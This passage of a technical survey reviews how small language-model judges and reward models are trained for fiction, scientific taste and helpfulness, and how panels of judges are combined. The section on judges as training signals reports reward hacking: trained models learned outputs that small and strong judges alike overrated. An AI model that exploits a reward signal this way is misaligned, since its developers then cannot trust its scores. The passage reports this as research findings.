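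### How a preference changes the weights

For a reward model that outputs only a score, training calculates a loss on each pair, which is high when the scores contradict the person's choice:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

As before, σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability, and log is the natural logarithm. Developers call this the Bradley–Terry loss, after two statisticians who published a model of paired comparisons in 1952.

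Suppose a reader prefers a quiet story to a showy one, but the model scores the quiet story 1.0 and the showy one 1.5. The difference is −0.5, so the model gives the reader's choice a probability of 38%, and the loss is 0.97. Gradient descent raises the quiet story's score and lowers the showy one's, each in proportion to 1 − 0.38, or 0.62. If each score moves by half that amount, the new scores are 1.31 and 1.19. The probability of the reader's choice rises to 53%, and the loss falls to 0.63.

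Training adjusts the model's weights rather than the scores directly, so each step also changes the scores of other stories with similar features. This allows the judge to generalise, but it can also lead it to prefer longer stories. If the model already scores the preferred story three points higher, the push on each score is only 0.05. The pairs it gets wrong therefore dominate training, including those where the reader made a mistake.

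When readers disagree, the loss is lowest if the model's probability for each story matches the share of readers who prefer it. If 70% prefer story A, its score should ideally be about 0.85 points higher than the other story's. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so a reward model's scores have no natural zero and do not correspond to ratings out of 5.

A judge can also learn to write its verdict through supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the correct words. These may be just "A" or "B", or an explanation followed by a choice. People rarely record their reasons, so developers often have a larger model write the explanations. For *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) started with more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations that professional screenwriters had compared. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro analyse each pair in both orders and kept about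 1,400 analyses whose verdicts matched the screenwriters' both times.

That filter removes the pairs on which Gemini and the screenwriters disagreed, which could teach a judge the most about screenwriters' taste. Li and colleagues used those pairs in a second stage, reinforcement learning, which needs no written explanations. The judge analyses each pair several times and gets a reward for each verdict that matches the human label. If two of eight verdicts match and each match scores 1 point, the average score is 0.25. Training makes the two matching analyses more likely, because they scored 0.75 above average, and the other six less likely, because they scored 0.25 below. If all eight match or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the judge learns nothing from the pair. Because the reward depends only on the verdict, training also reinforces bad reasoning that leads to the right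 verdict.

The table shows the trained judges' accuracy on 500 further pairs labelled by screenwriters.

| Qwen2.5 judge | Score only | Written verdict, fine-tuning | Written verdict, with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 51.8% | 58.2% | 64.5% |
| 14 billion | 53.2% | 61.8% | 66.7% |
| 32 billion | 54.1% | 63.1% | 68.3% |

Without further training, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62.0%. The standard error is about 2 points, so the smallest judge's lead over Claude could be due to chance. Reinforcement learning also used pairs that several large models had labelled unanimously, so human labels account for only part of the result. Score-only models did poorly here but may still suit fiction, since the best judge in LitBench was score-only and had about ten times as many human-labelled pairs.

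Written reasoning made the LitBench judges worse, but the cause may be training judges to imitate reasoning more than reasoning itself. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge to reason about Reddit stories. Its accuracy was 60.0% before training, 64.7% after it learned to imitate a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2% after reinforcement learning on its own verdicts.

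The labels in that experiment came from a 32-billion-parameter reference judge, which agreed with Reddit's voters on 79% of the test pairs. A judge that matches this reference 83.2% of the time could agree with the voters on 62% to 96% of pairs. If its disagreements with the reference were unrelated to the reference's disagreements with the voters, the figure would be about 69%.

### Scientific taste

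*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest comparison of judges before and after training at many sizes. Its judges were trained to predict which of two papers other researchers would cite more. The team collected 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date. The judges read only titles, abstracts and dates, and were trained with reinforcement learning on their verdicts.

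The first two columns below come from 1,000 pairs the researchers held back. The other columns show how the trained judges did on papers from 2025, after the training period, and on submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR, where the label is the reviewers' score.

| Judge | Untrained | Trained | Trained: 2025 papers | Trained: ICLR reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 5.3% | 61.9% | 66.3% | 73.7% |
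| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 28.0% | 72.8% | 65.9% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 50.2% | 76.6% | 68.8% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 58.2% | 79.9% | 72.5% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 63.5% | 81.5% | 73.9% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 58.1% | 77.3% | 80.9% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 69.7% | 82.7% | 83.1% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.3% | 57.9% | 58.7% | 68.9% |

A judge gets credit only if it picks the right paper in both presentation orders. Random guessing therefore scores 25%, and always choosing the paper shown first scores 0%. The smallest untrained judge's 5.3% score mostly reflects position bias, and much of its 57-point gain probably comes from learning to choose consistently.

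The stronger judges' gains are harder to explain that way. GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored 81.6% without this training. Training narrowed Qwen3-4B's gap to it from 23.5 points to 4.3, and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 matched it after training. Size still helped after training, though three-quarters of the improvement with size in the Qwen2.5 family came between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The base model mattered too, since the trained 8-billion-parameter Llama scored below the smallest Qwen.

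Citations are an imperfect measure of taste, because how much other researchers use or discuss a paper depends on the popularity of its topic and the fame of its authors as well as its quality. The judge is asked which paper has more citations, so it is forecasting attention, much as a LitBench judge forecasts upvotes. Tong and colleagues tested some of these influences by comparing papers linked to the same academic, and papers on closely matched topics. Training still raised the two Qwen3 judges' accuracy by between 8 and 12 points.

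The ICLR results are better evidence that the judges learned something about quality. Reviewers assess the work itself, and Qwen3-4B's agreement with them rose from 65.3% to 79.4% even though it was trained only on citations. But reviewers may share the field's fashions. Judging a research abstract is also not much like enjoying a story, so the experiment is stronger evidence that small judges can learn a community's preferences than that they can learn literary taste.

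### Edits by professional writers

For *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty and colleagues trained reward models on only 1,000 paragraphs written by language models, along with an edited version of each. Editing leaves the topic and most of the wording unchanged, so the two versions differ mainly in the quality of the prose. Each version also had a quality score from 1 to 10. Each paragraph supplied four training examples: the pair in both orders, and each version with its score.

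The best judge was ModernBERT-Large, which has about 0.4 billion parameters and doesn't generate text. It averaged 74.3% over five sets of pairs, compared with 70.2% for the best trained version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the researchers adjusted all of the small model's weights but used a lighter method for the large one. Among untrained judges, OpenAI's o3 scored 64.3% and GPT-4o scored 40.9%.

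Much of the small ModernBERT judge's lead comes from telling AI prose from human prose. On one set, where experts preferred human writing to AI versions, it scored 99.8% and GPT-4o scored 7.5%. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, scored 100% on that set and averaged 65.0% overall, slightly more than o3. On the only set where people wrote both texts, ModernBERT scored about the same as o3 (67.3% and 67.5%). Training on the edits evidently taught ModernBERT what professional writers dislike in AI prose, but not how to judge good human prose better than a large model without that training.

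Among AI-written texts, the judge's scores helped predict which version professional writers preferred. Nine writers ranked drafts and edited versions, and Chakrabarty and colleagues compared their preferences with the judge's scores. Writers preferred the higher-scoring version 55% of the time when two scores were within half a point of each other, and 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart.

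### One person's taste

If readers disagree because their tastes differ, a judge could try to learn one reader's taste at a time. Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, using the 48 stories from *Art or Artifice?*. Three experts had each answered five yes-or-no questions about every story, such as whether its ideas were original, giving 720 verdicts. The researchers trained Qwen judges with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on four-fifths of the verdicts and tested them on the rest.

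Ordinary fine-tuning on the experts' verdicts and explanations gave kappas of only 0.11 to 0.17. The proposed method raised them to between 0.36 and 0.43. It adds a "curiosity score", which measures how far an expert's explanation changes the model's initial opinion of the story:

curiosity = opinion after reading the explanation − opinion before reading it

This definition casts doubt on the gains. An explanation of why a plot is stale reveals the verdict, so a judge that receives a score based on that explanation indirectly receives the answer. The paper describes computing the score for new stories from the story and the question, but its formula also requires the explanation. The method did even better on a question not used in training, with kappas of 0.40 to 0.51. It could have learned each expert's taste, but a leak would produce the same result.

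The judge also identifies experts by the numbers 1 to 3, although ten people took part in the original study, so the same number may refer to different people for different stories. The weak result for ordinary fine-tuning is more dependable, and it suggests that a few hundred verdicts are too few to learn one person's taste in fiction.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, found a similar difficulty with advice and general questions. Each pair has one answer that meets a particular user's stated criteria and one written to avoid them, and human checkers found both answers generally good. Without the user's history, a 1-billion-parameter reward model averaged 66.9% over three domains, an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family 68.5%, and GPT-5.1 67.7%. Size made almost no difference, presumably because none of the models had information about the user.

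Five 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on the benchmark's data did no better, scoring between 49% and 68%. Most used personalisation methods, but all five had only one request per user to learn from. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 72% to 76%, but it wrote the answers in the test, which may have given it an advantage.

### Helpfulness

Small reward models have done much better at predicting the preferences of chatbot users as a group. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million preference pairs, using only the Bradley–Terry loss. The table shows separate results for people's votes between chatbot answers and for pairs in which one answer is correct.

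| Judge | Human votes | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6 billion | 65.3% | 68.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 1.7 billion | 67.6% | 70.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4 billion | 69.5% | 74.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8 billion | 70.6% | 75.1% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.2 1 billion | 66.6% | 67.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.2 3 billion | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8 billion | 77.3% | 83.4% |
| INF-ORM, an earlier 70-billion reward model | 64.2% | 64.4% |
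| GPT-4o, untrained | 67.7% | 67.1% |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model predicted people's votes as well as GPT-4o did, and even the smallest model beat an earlier reward model more than 100 times its size. Size helped about equally in predicting votes and judging correctness. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's lead over guessing was 74% of the 8-billion-parameter model's on votes and 73% on correctness. These results don't support the idea that trained small judges are especially weak on subjective questions.

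The base model again mattered as much as size. With the same training data and a similar number of parameters, Llama 3.1 beat Qwen3 by nearly 7 points on votes, which is more than Qwen3 gained by going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. But in the experiment on scientific papers, Llama 3.1 was the weakest of the trained models.

The pattern was different for J1, a family of judges trained to reason before answering. In the same comparison, its 70-billion-parameter version beat the 8-billion-parameter one by 6 points on votes and by 14 on correctness. Extra size seems to help a reasoning judge more when the task has an answer it can work out.

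### Other readers, genres and languages

Good results on one group's preferences often don't carry over to other tests of writing, as happened with LitBench's reward model. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case. In its benchmark, a judge picks the best of four stories, so guessing gives 25%. The small judge trained on professional writers' edits scored 24.0%. It had been trained on single paragraphs, which give little practice in judging plot or character.

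Training on stories worked much better on this benchmark. Among 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 rose from 53.5% to 75.0% and Llama from 24.3% to 61.4%. GPT-4o scored 66.3% without this training. However, four large models ranked most of the stories. People checked the result and ranked stories themselves only when the models strongly disagreed, so the benchmark partly measures agreement with large models.

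Few of the roughly 100,000 training pairs record readers' choices either. About 6,000 come from the popularity of stories on a Chinese website, and about 40,000 are based on the assumption that human writing, or writing guided by it, is better. A language model labelled most of the rest. A separate test with human rankings gives better evidence that the training improved agreement with people. For each of about 100 premises, the trained judges chose one of 16 stories as the best, and people ranked their choice below another reward model's in less than 30% of direct comparisons.

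Tong and colleagues measured transfer between scientific fields by training some judges only on computer science papers. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on physics papers rose by 8.8 points, compared with 22.4 after training on all fields. In the Qwen2.5 family, size made a large difference:

| Qwen2.5 judge | Physics, trained on all fields | Physics, trained on computer science only |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 60.3% | 52.4% |
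| 3 billion | 70.6% | 63.5% |
| 7 billion | 73.2% | 66.5% |
| 14 billion | 77.1% | 76.5% |
| 32 billion | 79.4% | 79.1% |

The three smaller judges lost about 7 points when their training left out physics, and the two larger ones lost almost nothing. Smaller models may need examples from a field to recognise what matters in it, even when they have trained on neighbouring fields. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost 10 points, though it uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token.

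There is less evidence about transfer between languages. The English-trained reward model in the Korean study agreed with Korean annotators on ordinary pairs but missed false statements about Korea. Xia and colleagues trained on Chinese and English together, so their result can't show whether taste learned in one language carries over to the other.

### How many labels are enough

More labeled pairs keep helping, but each one adds less. Tong and colleagues found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. At that rate, going from 10,000 to 100,000 pairs adds about as much accuracy as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

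For Reddit stories, training a judge on more than about 20,000 pairs may improve it only slightly. Raychev and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter reference judge on 21,000 pairs from LitBench, and it agreed with voters 79% of the time. The best 8-billion-parameter judge in LitBench reached 78% with about 44,000 pairs. However, the two judges were tested on different pairs, and the larger model may have needed fewer labels. Noise in the votes could also limit both judges. If chance had put the less popular story ahead in one pair in five, even a judge that always picked the story most readers prefer would match only 80% of the labels.

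Label quality also matters. In the Skywork experiments, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the initial model, but about 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model on average. When Liu and colleagues compared ways of checking a small batch, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the average score, and filtering by people added 2.3.

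The gain also depended on how people did the checking. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels added 0.4 points. When they also had guidelines for each request, search engines and other tools, their labels added 3.2 points. Both figures are averages over benchmarks that mostly test correctness, safety and instruction following, where looking up a fact or running code helps. Such tools would help less in choosing between two poems.

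Cheap forum votes can replace some of the expensive human labels used to train a judge. Wang and colleagues trained their WorldPM models on 15 million pairs of forum answers, then fine-tuned them on sets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 human preferences. The forum training improved results with all three sets, by more than 5% on many tests. A developer with a few thousand ratings from the intended readers could therefore start from a model trained on forum votes.

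### Judges as training signals

When a judge supplies the rewards for training another model, that model learns to produce outputs that score highly, which tend to include whatever the judge overrates. Its outputs may also differ from the texts the developer used to test the judge.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared small judges that reason before scoring with small judges that do not. The judges had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They learned to imitate the scores of a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, and then supplied the rewards for training other models. On a fixed test set, the reasoning judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b only slightly better than the others did.

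Models trained with non-reasoning judges got higher and higher scores from those judges while their scores from the large judge fell. Models trained with reasoning judges scored well with the large judge too, but they did so by learning to produce outputs that the small judges, the large judge and some other strong judges all overrated. A high score from a stronger judge is therefore not enough to show that training has worked.

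Raychev and colleagues got the opposite ranking for creative writing. Their reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs, but judges that gave only a verdict trained better writing models in seven of eight comparisons, according to the 32-billion-parameter reference judge. The two studies may differ because the first study's reference judge reasons before scoring, while the second's does not. In both studies, the small judges that worked like the reference judge ranked higher, possibly because they shared more of its preferences.

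Two other results suggest caution about the reference in the second study. A different judge, with 235 billion parameters, compared the best outputs and chose those from the verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from the verdict-only judge's best-rated writer began with the same line.

Accuracy on fixed pairs was also a poor guide to which version of a judge to use. A reasoning judge that agreed with the reference on 79.2% of pairs trained a better writer than a later version that agreed on 82.3%. The judge's size was a better guide. For a 4-billion-parameter writer, replacing a 4-billion-parameter verdict-only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the writer's best rating by 231 points. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means winning about 79% of comparisons, though again only according to the reference judge.

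Human readers have confirmed that a trained judge can improve another model's stories. Li and colleagues used their judge to train a 72-billion-parameter writing model. On 300 new prompts, people preferred the trained model's story 72.4% of the time and the starting model's 17.5%, and the rest were ties. The trained model also won 62.7% of comparisons with a model trained by the same method using a judge that gave only scores.

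Tong and colleagues used their 4-billion-parameter judge to train a model that proposes research ideas. A panel of three large models preferred the trained model's ideas to the starting model's 81.5% of the time, compared with 73.0% when the same small judge was used without being trained first. Training the judge helped, but without human ratings, we can't tell whether the small judge and the panel may be overrating the same ideas.

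### Labels and cultural knowledge

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. The 43,827 pairs used to train the LitBench judges contain at most 5.5 kilobytes of information about readers' choices, and the 720,341 pairs of papers contain at most 90 kilobytes. Morris and colleagues estimate that a model with 1 billion parameters can store about 450,000 kilobytes. The judge also reads the texts, but training rewards it only for choosing correctly. So few labels can hardly teach a judge a body of literature, but they can teach it how much weight to give to qualities it already recognises.

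That small judges succeed after training is therefore evidence that they already had much of the knowledge these tests required. This undermines the claim that small judges fail on such texts because they lack cultural knowledge. The conclusion doesn't depend on the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Beyond Correctness*, whose high score other researchers could not reproduce.

The argument may still hold for texts that depend on rarer knowledge. Voters on r/WritingPrompts mostly reward popular kinds of English fiction, and professional writers often remove clichés from AI prose. A small model has probably learned the common patterns involved in both. None of these studies trained a small judge on stories like the one in *JuICE* that uses jasmine as a sign of peace. Labels from Indonesian readers could teach a judge that they dislike this use of jasmine, but the judge would need more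 labels for each other custom it didn't know. A larger model might have learned many of these customs from ordinary text.

Larger judges also kept some advantages after training. They agreed with screenwriters slightly more often, provided better training signals for writers and, in one model family, needed fewer examples from a new field. Those advantages could come from broader knowledge or better reading. Human labels can make up for much of a smaller judge's disadvantage when it will judge the same kind of text that people rated for its training. When labels are scarce or the texts keep changing, a larger base model is the safer choice.

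## Combining several judges

A developer with too few labels to train a judge can run several untrained judges and combine their verdicts by voting or averaging. Small judges need little enough compute to make this practical. Whether it works depends mostly on how often the judges make the same mistakes.

### Why voting should help

Suppose nine judges each pick the story readers prefer in 60% of pairs, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least five of them are:

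P(majority is right) = Σ C(9, m) × 0.6^m × 0.4^(9−m), summed over m = 5 to 9

Here C(9, m) is the number of ways to choose m judges from nine. The total is 73%, about what the best untrained judge scored on LitBench. With 101 judges instead of nine, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

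Majority voting lowers accuracy when the judges are usually wrong. On Chinese promotional writing, the untrained judges in *Beyond Correctness* picked the preferred text in about 38% of pairs. A majority vote of nine independent judges at that level would be right 23% of the time.

Voting can also reduce accuracy when one judge is much better than the others. On LitBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with readers on 73% of pairs, Qwen2.5-7B on 60% and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 58%. Even if their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of the three would be right only 70% of the time. The best weighting for independent judges gives each one the logarithm of its odds of being right, which here is 1.00, 0.40 and 0.33. The two weaker judges' combined weight is less than Claude's, so the weighted panel always gives Claude's answer. If the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 replaced Claude,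 making all three judges small, a simple majority would be right 66.6% of the time, again assuming independent mistakes. That is less than a point above Gemma's 65.7% alone.

### Effective votes

Real judges do not make errors independently. Two judges that are each wrong on 40% of pairs are both wrong on 16% of pairs if their errors are independent, but on about 25% if their errors have a correlation of 0.391.

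The survey statistician Leslie Kish worked out how much such overlap costs. If each judge's error has variance v and the average correlation between two judges' errors is r, the average of k judges has an error variance of

v × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Fully independent judges would need only k / (1 + (k − 1)r) members to reach the same variance, so this is the number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

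Nine judges with a correlation of r = 0.391 count as 9 / 4.128, or 2.18, effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the total above 1/r, which is about 2.56. Reducing the correlation helps more, since nine judges with r = 0.2 count as about 3.5 effective votes.

The effect on accuracy depends on how the shared errors are distributed. In one simple model, some pairs are harder than others, and each pair is equally hard for every judge. Suppose the chance of a correct verdict varies across pairs according to a beta distribution, with a mean of 60% and enough spread to give a correlation of 0.391 between judges' errors. The majority of nine judges is then right about 62% of the time, compared with 73% if the judges were independent.

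### Repeated samples and different families

Developers can collect more verdicts by running one judge several times or by using judges from different model families. These two methods reduce different errors. A judge's score can be off because of random variation between runs, because of a bias of its own, or because of a bias that all the judges share. Let s and t be the typical sizes of the random error and of a judge's own bias, and let B be the shared bias. If k judges have independent biases of their own and each scores an answer m times, the expected squared error of the average is

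B² + t²/k + s²/(km)

The table sets all three sizes to 1.

| Scores averaged | Shared bias | Judges' own biases | Random error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| One judge, eight times | 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Eight judges, once each | 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.25 |
| Eight judges, eight times each | 1 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 1.14 |

Running eight equally good judges once each removes more error than running one judge eight times. Neither method reduces the bias that the judges share.

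Repeated sampling can still raise a judge's benchmark score. In *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, Lail (2026) had GPT-5.4 score each of four answers from 1 to 10. Averaging eight scores for each answer raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%. The smallest version, GPT-5.4 nano, reached 71.4% with eight scores per answer. This is close to the full model's accuracy with one score per answer, at 40% of the cost.

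Much of that gain may come from breaking ties. Lail counted a tie for the highest score as an error, and averaging reduced ties from 353 to 77 among 1,753 questions. If every tie was between the correct answer and one other, choosing between them at random would have raised the single-score result to about 82% and the eight-score result to about 84%. Apart from breaking ties, averaging could therefore have added as little as 2 points. The benchmark also has no category for creative writing.

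Averaging repeated scores does little for a judge whose scores barely vary, like the small Llama judge in Tiwari's experiment. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, makes the scores vary more. For GPT-5.4, averaging added 4.6 points at a temperature of 0 and 9.8 points at a temperature of 1.

### Three cheaper judges against GPT-4

The idea of replacing one large judge with a panel goes back to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which compared GPT-4 with a panel of Command R (35 billion parameters), Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The panel's models come from three companies and were cheaper than GPT-4, but Command R is too large to be a small judge as defined here, and the sizes of the other two are unpublished.

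Most of the tests used factual questions with reference answers. The judges and human annotators each decided whether a model's answer contained the reference answer, and the first three rows show the judges' Cohen's kappa with the annotators. For the last row, the judges compared models' answers to 500 hard prompts, and the figure is the correlation between the resulting model ranking and Chatbot Arena's public ranking.

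| Test | GPT-4 | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |
| Chatbot Arena ranking | 0.817 | 0.883 | 0.917 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all four tests, at between a seventh and an eighth of the cost. But GPT-4 was an unusually weak judge on the factual questions. Verga and colleagues suspected that it was using outside knowledge when it only had to match two answers. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, still below Haiku's and the panel's.

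The panel's lead over its own best member was much smaller, and Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel on HotpotQA. Only the Chatbot Arena result concerns people's preferences, and it measures how whole models rank when averaged over hundreds of prompts. A panel can do well on that measure and still often disagree with people about individual answers.

A clearer benefit was that the panel reduced favouritism. On one set of questions, each model received its most generous score, relative to the annotators' verdicts, when it judged itself. On another set, the panel's errors varied less across the evaluated models than any single judge's, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5. Judges from other families don't share a model's preference for its own answers, so combining families should dilute that bias.

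### Nine judges from seven families

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much information a larger panel adds. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They labelled 1,000 items from each of three natural language inference datasets. For MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For AlphaNLI, it picks the likelier of two explanations for what happened between two events. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common choice as correct. The judges also compared 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, an older test of reward models.

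The last column estimates how accurate the panel would be if the judges kept their individual error rates but made their mistakes independently.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel | Best member | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

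On every dataset, the nine-judge panel provides about as much information as two independent judges, and it never meaningfully beats its best member. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, whereas the expected number would be below one if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

A developer needs human labels to find out which judge is best before relying on it alone. Kohli identified the best judge using the same items used to compare it with the panel, which slightly inflates its score. With 1,000 items, chance is unlikely to explain its 6.5-point lead on SNLI, but could explain part of its smaller leads.

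Some items have more than one reasonable reading, and all the judges may choose a reading that only a minority of people prefer. This ambiguity explains part of the correlation between the judges' errors, but not most of it. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. Ten people sampled from the same data had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, so people's errors overlap too, but much less.

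Choosing judges from different companies helped surprisingly little. On MNLI, the average correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the total to 1.93 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason first raised their average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

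Kohli also tried to improve on the simple majority. One method weighted each judge by its accuracy. Another, Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, estimated each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without human labels. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. A third method, which weighted the judges by how their errors overlapped, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

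The 11% figure describes only the methods tested, not the limit of what weighting can do. Giving all the weight to the best judge, for example, would close 46% of the gap on SNLI. Weighting by accuracy changed little on MNLI because the judges' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%, so their weights were nearly equal.

### How many people a panel is worth

A panel might be useful because its votes split in roughly the same way as people's, for example 60% for one label, 30% for another and 10% for a third. Counting correct and incorrect verdicts does not measure this. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested how well the votes matched, using 32 judges from ten companies on the same three inference datasets.

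One of their measures asks how many randomly chosen people would be needed to estimate the full human split as accurately as the panel does. In the example above, the expected squared error of a sample of m people is

(1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1²) / m = 0.54 / m

If the panel splits 90%, 10% and 0%, its squared error is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14, so it is worth 0.54 / 0.14, or about 3.9 people. Averaged over each dataset, the 32 judges together were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people. Li and colleagues estimate from the trend that doubling the panel to 64 judges would add at most 0.12 of a person.

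Another measure compares the variety in the judges' departures from the human split with the variety that would be expected from randomly chosen people. By this measure, the panel is worth 4.2 to 6.5 people. This number is higher, but judges can be wrong in many different ways and still estimate people's opinions poorly. By the nine-judge study's measure, the 32 judges had only about two effective votes.

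Li and colleagues also had a different set of 32 judges decide whether 1,000 online comments were toxic, which is a more subjective question. The panel was worth 1.5 people in estimating how people's answers split and 2.8 in variety. Both figures are lower than on the inference datasets, but subjectivity may not be the cause, because the judges and the way the comments were chosen also differed.

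The choice of judges mattered more than their number. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges, tried every replacement of one or two members, and picked the most varied panel that was also more accurate than the original. In all eight cases (four datasets and two panel sizes), this raised the measure of variety by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the replacements between 15th and 32nd. Replacing a strong judge that repeats the others' mistakes with a weaker one that makes different mistakes can therefore improve a panel.

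The accuracy gains are weak evidence, because the search tried thousands of panels, kept only those that improved accuracy and measured the gains on the same items used to select them. Some would have improved by luck, so a developer should choose a panel on one set of labelled items and test it on another. The new panels also matched the human split better, reducing the squared error by 10% to 25%, although the search did not select for this.

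### Removing a bias that judges share

The formula for effective votes applies when every judge has equal weight, but unequal weights can sometimes cancel a shared bias. Suppose a story deserves a 6, and ornate prose adds 1 point to Judge 1's score and 2 points to Judge 2's. The judges give it 7 and 8, for an average of 7.5. Their errors always rise and fall together, so the formula gives them one effective vote. But doubling Judge 1's score and subtracting Judge 2's gives 14 − 8 = 6, the correct score.

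This works only because one judge is more sensitive to ornate prose than the other, and the developer needs to know how sensitive each one is. If ornate prose added 2 points to both scores, both judges would give the story an 8, and any weights that add up to 1 would also give 8. Subtracting scores also magnifies random error. If the two judges' random errors are independent and equally large, this combination has ten times the error variance of a simple average.

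Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to work this out from the judges' scores alone. They treat each score as the sum of quality, other shared influences such as length, and the judge's own errors. They first separate links between particular pairs of judges from hidden influences that affect many judges. By default, they assume the strongest of these influences is quality and weight each judge by how closely its scores follow quality.

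The tests used between 11 and 20 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On six datasets of numerical ratings, the method's scores were closer to the reference ratings than those of every simpler method. The paper's headline 26.8% reduction in error is relative to a majority vote on chat answers. On the same answers, the method's error was about 9% lower than that of a simple average. On Reddit users' preferences between replies, a majority vote scored 62.6%, while one version of the method scored 69.5% and another 54.3%, so the wrong version can do worse than a majority vote.

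The assumption that quality is the strongest shared influence is doubtful for fiction. If other judges share Llama 3.3's preference for AI stories, the strongest pattern in their scores of a mixed collection may be whether a human or an AI wrote each story. The method would then treat AI style as quality and give the most weight to the judges that reward it most. When the assumption may not hold, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify which influence reflects quality.

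Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that judges' scores alone can't always distinguish quality from an irrelevant feature that also affects the scores. In their example, the two vary equally and are unrelated to each other, so swapping their labels would produce exactly the same distribution of scores. Collecting more answers or adding more judges of the same kind would therefore not help.

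Their solution is to change the answers and see how the scores respond. A program or a language model rewrites an answer to alter its formatting, length or presentation, while trying to leave its quality the same. The judges score both versions, and any difference should come from the surface change or from random error. The method reduces the parts of the scores that respond most to the rewrites, then chooses weights w to maximise

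variation between answers / (sensitivity to rewrites + ρ × Σ w²)

The constant ρ limits how strongly the method can favour the judges that respond least. Shin and Sala also found that judges whose scores changed most after rewriting tended to agree less with the reference ratings, so rewriting can help identify poor judges without human labels.

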